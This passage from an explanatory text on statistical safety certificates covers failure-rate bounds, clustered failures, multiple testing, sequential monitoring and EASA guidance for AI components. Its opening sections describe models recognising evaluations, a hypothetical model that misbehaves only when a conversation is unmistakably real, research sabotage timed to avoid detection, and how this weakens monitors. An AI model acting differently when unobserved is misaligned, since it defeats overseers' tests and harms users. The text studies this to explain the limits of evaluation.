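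The figures apply to the transcripts in the benchmark. Li and colleagues took their examples of real use from public sources, which probably differ from any one company's traffic. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores on the transcripts from real use. Asking a model directly draws its attention to the question, so it may notice less when nobody asks. But the method assumes honest answers, and a model that hid its ability would score lower.

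A high AUROC shows that test inputs differ from real ones, but the model may not act on the difference. A model that ignored every sign of a test could have the same failure rate in both settings. But a model could also misbehave only in use without classifying every case correctly, by behaving well by default and misbehaving only when a conversation was unmistakably real. Suppose 5% of real conversations contain clear signs that they are real, and almost no tests do. The model could then pass 10,000 tests without a failure, which supports a limit of 0.07% on its failure rate at β = 0.001, and still fail in 5% of conversations in use.

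More realistic tests can reduce the difference. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the tools and prompts of Claude Code, a coding assistant, for their simulated company, then ran real tasks from their institute's use of the assistant through the simulation. When asked to pick the test from a pair of transcripts, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable because their tasks differed from the institute's ordinary work. Souly and colleagues argue that this does no harm if the same tasks are equally common in real use, since the model would then suspect a test there too. But that condition is hard to meet for dangerous tasks that are rare in real use.

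Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. Outputs from a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of not being caught.

Some developers compare how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in real traffic and in all its safety evaluations except the one that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The report warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this caution. A linear classifier reading the internal activity of six open-weight models separated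 test prompts from prompts in real use, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model.

The same difference can undermine a separate monitor. If a team calibrates the monitor on what a model writes in tests and the model writes differently in use, the monitor's miss rate can change even if the monitor is unchanged.

Random audits avoid the problem by sampling from actual use. If reviewers label 10,000 conversations chosen at random after they take place, the binomial bound gives an upper limit on the share of failures in that period's traffic, and there is no separate test for the model to recognise. The reviewers must be able to spot the failures, though, and an audit finds harmful conversations only after users have had them.

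## Checking a finished certificate

A buyer or regulator who receives a certificate usually took no part in the tests. The driving agent's certificate, for example, is based on 3 collisions in 10,000 rollouts and gives an upper limit of 0.0013 on the violation probability, with 99.9% confidence. Recomputing this limit takes a minute and catches arithmetic errors, but it doesn't show whether the rollouts were really 10,000 independent tests or whether 0.0013 is the number the buyer needs.

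### Were the tests independent?

The buyer should ask how many separate runs the testing included and which runs the failures came from. For example, a chatbot's developer reports 12 harmful replies in 10,000 and certifies that the rate of harmful replies is at most 0.27%, at β = 0.001. The replies come from 500 conversations of 20 replies each. Independent failures would almost certainly be spread over 11 or 12 conversations, so if all 12 come from just two, the failures cluster and the calculation is wrong because it assumes independence.

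Counting conversations instead gives 2 failures in 500 and an upper limit of 2.2% on the share of conversations with a harmful reply, eight times as high as the previous limit. Since the conversations are equally long, the share of replies that are harmful can't be higher than the share of conversations that contain one.

Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size,

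$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same conversation. With m = 20, a correlation of 0.1 reduces 10,000 replies to an effective 3,448, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to 952. The formula is only a rough guide for rare failures, because a handful of them can't give a reliable estimate of ρ. It is safer to use the conversation as the unit.

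Conversations written by the same tester can also be similar. If 50 testers wrote ten conversations each, N could be as low as 50, and the limit would be 13% even with no failures.

### Did anyone look at the test data first?

A test set older than the component, or a threshold just past one of the test failures, suggests that the team used the test results to make its choices. The buyer should ask how many versions the team tried on the same data.

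If the team tried 20 alarm thresholds and certified the one it preferred, which had 3 collisions, the chance that at least one of the 20 limits is false can be as high as 2%. The team can bring this chance back to 0.1% by dividing β by 20, much as Dietrich and colleagues divided it among failure counts, and solving B(3; 10,000, ε) = 0.00005. This raises the limit from 0.0013 to 0.0017.

The correction must include every threshold on the list, even those the team rejected. If the team invented new thresholds after seeing the failures, nobody can say how many it would have considered, so the team should test the final threshold on fresh data.

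A team can avoid dividing β by planning its tests in advance. If it needs a limit of 0.0015, it can list the 20 thresholds from most to least cautious, test them in that order at the full β, and stop at the first that fails. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which has probability at most β. A threshold can then pass with up to four collisions in 10,000 rollouts, compared with two if the team divides β by 20.

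Retraining raises the same problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* warns that correcting the data or the training after a disappointing test may require a new, independent test set.

### What β means

β is not the chance that the component fails, so a summary that turns "99.9% confidence" into "99.9% safe" is wrong. A hundred rollouts without a failure support a limit of 4.5% at β = 0.01. The confidence is 99%, yet the component may fail in one case out of 22. With 10,000 clean rollouts, the confidence could still be 99% but the limit would be 0.046%.

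Papers use the same letters for different quantities, which makes the quantities easier to confuse. Lindemann and colleagues write δ for the chance that a new case falls outside the predicted range, whereas Calafiore writes δ for the chance that the calibration data were unrepresentative. In EASA's paper, ε is the permitted gap between the error rates in development and in operation, not the error rate itself. If a certificate contains only one probability, the guarantee may be marginal, with no separate confidence level.

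β also isn't the chance that a particular certificate is false. Say 100 components take a test with β = 5%. Ninety have failure rates just above the limit, and the other ten are good enough to have an even chance of passing. About 4.5 bad components and 5 good ones pass, so almost half of the certificates are false. A buyer should therefore ask how many other components the supplier submitted to the same test.

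A very small β should add little to a reader's trust in a certificate. Lin and Bansal's β of 10⁻¹⁶ practically rules out an unlucky sample, but a programming error or a mislabelled collision is far more likely.

### Simulated tests and real use

The driving agent's rollouts took place in a simulator, so the bound of 0.0013 applies only to its failure rate in that simulator. A certificate that reports no real-world tests should prompt questions about how the team validated its simulator. The behaviour of simulated people matters as much as the physics. If a language model played the user in a chatbot's tests, the bound applies only to users who behave like that model.

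A few successful real tests are weak evidence of safety. An agent that crashed on 1.3% of real drives, ten times the certified limit, would have a 77% chance of completing 20 drives without a crash and a 2% chance of completing 300. Even 300 drives without a crash support a limit no lower than 2.3% at β = 0.001. The simulated results can't lower this limit unless the team can justify an assumption about how far the simulator is from reality, such as a total variation distance to add to ε.

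EASA prefers real-world test data, with synthetic data for cases such as flight at or beyond the aircraft's limits. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of a more detailed simulation, and lets all their test data come from that simulation. The developer must then document the simulation's accuracy and deal with the added uncertainty, because a learned surrogate can be "another step away from reality".

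### From one use to many

The limit of 0.0013 applies to a single drive. If drives are independent and each fails with probability ε, the chance of at least one failure in n drives is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

At a failure probability of ε = 0.0013 per drive, the chance of at least one failure is 12% in 100 independent drives and 73% in 1,000. The expected number of failures in 1,000 drives is 1.3 even if the drives aren't independent, but the chance of at least one then depends on how failures cluster. It could be anywhere from 0.13%, if all the drives fail together, to 100%.

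β doesn't grow with use, because the team drew its test data only once. If the limit is false, it is false for all 1,000 drives.

To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 drives below 1%, however the drives depend on each other, the team needs a failure probability limit of 0.00001 per drive. This is the one-in-100,000 rate from the black-swan example, and certifying it at β = 0.001 takes about 691,000 clean rollouts. Treating each block of 1,000 drives as one sample requires about as many, since the 688 clean blocks needed contain 688,000 drives.

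### Combining certificates

A system may have several components, each with its own certificate. Calafiore's rule for combining them is to add the ε's and add the β's. If component j has a violation probability of at most ε_j with confidence 1−β_j, then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one component fails}) \le \sum_j \varepsilon_j \quad \text{with confidence at least } 1-\sum_j \beta_j.$$

The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The chance that at least one certificate is false is therefore at most the sum of the β's. If all the certificates are true, the chance that at least one component fails is at most the sum of the ε's. The components needn't be independent, and the team can use the same data for all of them, but every certificate must apply to the cases the complete system will face.

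For five components with the driving agent's numbers, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.0065, with 99.5% confidence. If their failures were known to be independent, this limit would fall only to 0.00648.

The rule requires much more data for long tasks. If a task has 1,000 steps and the team wants a 1% limit for the whole task at β = 0.001, each step's equal share is ε = 0.00001 and β = 0.000001. Certifying every step separately would take about 1.38 million recorded tasks without a failure. If the team instead counts each task as one pass or failure, 688 tasks without a failure are enough. Separate certificates make sense mainly when the team tested the components separately or needs a safety margin for each step.

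Calafiore illustrates the second case with a model that predicts a system's output four steps ahead. He used 120 calibration tasks to set a margin for each step. The risk limits for the four steps added up to 22%, with a combined confidence of 91–93%, but on average only about 6% of new trajectories left the margins. Most of this difference comes from the small calibration set. By the Beta law for conformal thresholds, the four average risks sum to 10/121, or 8.3%. Adding the limits ignores the overlap between failures at different steps, but that overlap explains only the drop from 8.3% to about 6%.

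How a team divides the permitted risk between steps also affects the result. In Calafiore's planning test, the total permitted risk was always 22%, and a controller chose the largest input that its margins allowed. When the later steps received more of the risk, the input averaged 0.35 and the system broke its output limit 1.7% of the time. With the shares reversed, the input averaged 0.24 and the system broke the limit 0.25% of the time.

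### Monitoring after deployment

Conditions change after testing, so an operator needs to notice if the failure rate rises above ε. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day causes too many false alarms. If each day's test has a 1% false-alarm rate on new data, the chance of at least one in 100 days is 63%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that traditional confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance.

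Sequential tests allow the operator to check after every case. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, present theirs as a series of bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most ε. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Let z_i be 1 if case i is a failure and 0 if it isn't. After t cases, the bettor's wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\big),$$

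where λ_i is the size of the bet, chosen before case i and small enough to keep the wealth from becoming negative.

If a case fails with probability p, its factor averages 1 + λ_i(p−ε), which is at most 1 when p is at most ε. The bettor therefore can't expect to gain while the component meets its limit. The factor is called an e-value because it is never negative and its average is at most 1 if the claim is true.

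If the claim is true, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/η is at most η, by Ville's inequality. Even if the bettor's rule is to stop at 1/η, the average wealth is still at most 1, so the probability of reaching 1/η can't exceed η. An operator who accepts a 1% chance of ever having a false alarm can therefore sound the alarm when the wealth reaches 100.

For the driving agent, ε is 0.0013. With λ at about 4.005, each crash multiplies the wealth by 5 and each safe drive multiplies it by 0.9948. These factors are also likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the outcome is at a failure rate of 0.65% and at 0.13%. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes the likelihood ratio as the simplest e-value. The alarm sounds if crashes come quickly enough:

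| Crashes since monitoring began | Alarm sounds if they occur within |
|---|---|
| 3 | 45 drives |
| 4 | 355 drives |
| 5 | 664 drives |

At the certified limit, 355 drives would produce about 0.5 crashes on average. If the true crash rate were 1.3%, the alarm would typically go off after around 330 drives and four crashes.

The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the drives are not independent, as long as each drive's chance of failure, given everything that happened before, is at most ε. The alarm should detect an adaptive attacker who pushes that chance above ε, but the test can respond only after failures have occurred.

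The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the component meets its limit. With this bet size, the bettor gains in the long run only if the failure rate is above about 0.32%, so a doubling to 0.26% would probably go unnoticed. Smaller bets can detect smaller increases but take longer to detect large ones.

A good record also delays the alarm. After 10,000 drives with 3 crashes, the wealth has shrunk to about 3 × 10⁻²¹. If the failure rate then jumped to 1.3%, the alarm would sound after roughly 3,300 more drives and 43 crashes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) calculates the evidence from a chosen starting time onwards, which suggests a remedy. The operator can start a new test every week for 100 weeks, put a hundredth of the initial wealth on each, and sound the alarm when their total wealth reaches 100. Ville's inequality still applies to this total. If the rate jumps just after a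 test starts, the alarm sounds after about 600 drives and eight crashes.

Timans and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers all times for one threshold, but not several thresholds at once. An operator who monitors 20 thresholds can correct for this by waiting until a threshold's wealth reaches 2,000 instead of 100.

Their test also needs the outcome of every case. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many from a model. For example, a language-model judge flags 4% of this week's unlabelled conversations as failures. In a sample that people also checked, the judge flagged 5% and people found failures in 3%. The judge's rate was two percentage points too high in that sample, so the estimate for this week is 4% minus two points, or 2%. This correction is right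 on average even if the judge is poor. The method raises an alarm when a lower limit on the average failure rate since deployment exceeds an upper limit on the original rate plus a tolerance.

This method averages over the whole deployment, so earlier good results can hide a recent rise in failures. If the failure rate rises by one percentage point after 50 good weeks and the tolerance is half a point, the average would take more than 50 further weeks to exceed the tolerance, even with perfect labels. The operator could restart the average regularly and divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the periods.

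These methods monitor the failure rate rather than every change in the data. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for this because some changes do too little harm to justify retraining or human intervention.

Timans and colleagues also reverse the bet, so that a team can keep testing a component until there is enough evidence for a certificate. If the rollouts are i.i.d., safe ones now raise the wealth and failures reduce it. To certify a limit of 0.001 at β = 0.001, the driving team could use likelihood ratios that compare a failure rate of 0.03% with one of 0.1%. With 3 failures, it would need about 15,000 rollouts, compared with 13,060 if it had fixed the number in advance, but it could stop as soon as the wealth reached 1,000. It would have to choose this method before the first rollout.

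### What EASA asks for

EASA's concept paper says developers "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" and then verify them on the test data. They must also use the test results in the safety assessment and explain any difference from the performance measures used for the bound.

The paper gives an example of such a bound based on the VC dimension d:

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\beta)}{N}}.$$

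With 10,000 training cases and β = 0.001, the permitted gap between the error rates in development and in operation is 9 percentage points for d = 10 and 55 points for d = 1,000. Reducing the gap to 0.1 points for d = 1,000 would take about 17 billion training cases. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too large for neural networks. For now, it suggests using bounds from the testing phase that don't depend on the model's complexity, such as the binomial bound, and notes that these require a large test set.

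For attacks, the paper recommends adversarial test cases instead of a bound on the failure rate. It suggests using optimisation programs to find inputs that fool the component, then retraining the component on them.

EASA also doesn't accept components that keep learning in operation. This may rule out alarm thresholds that adapt after every error, but a sequential test that only alerts the operator leaves the component unchanged. A developer who wants to reuse an approved component in a different installation or for a new application must meet the requirement for a generalisation bound again.

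The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has since begun turning its approach into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and EASA planned a second for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.
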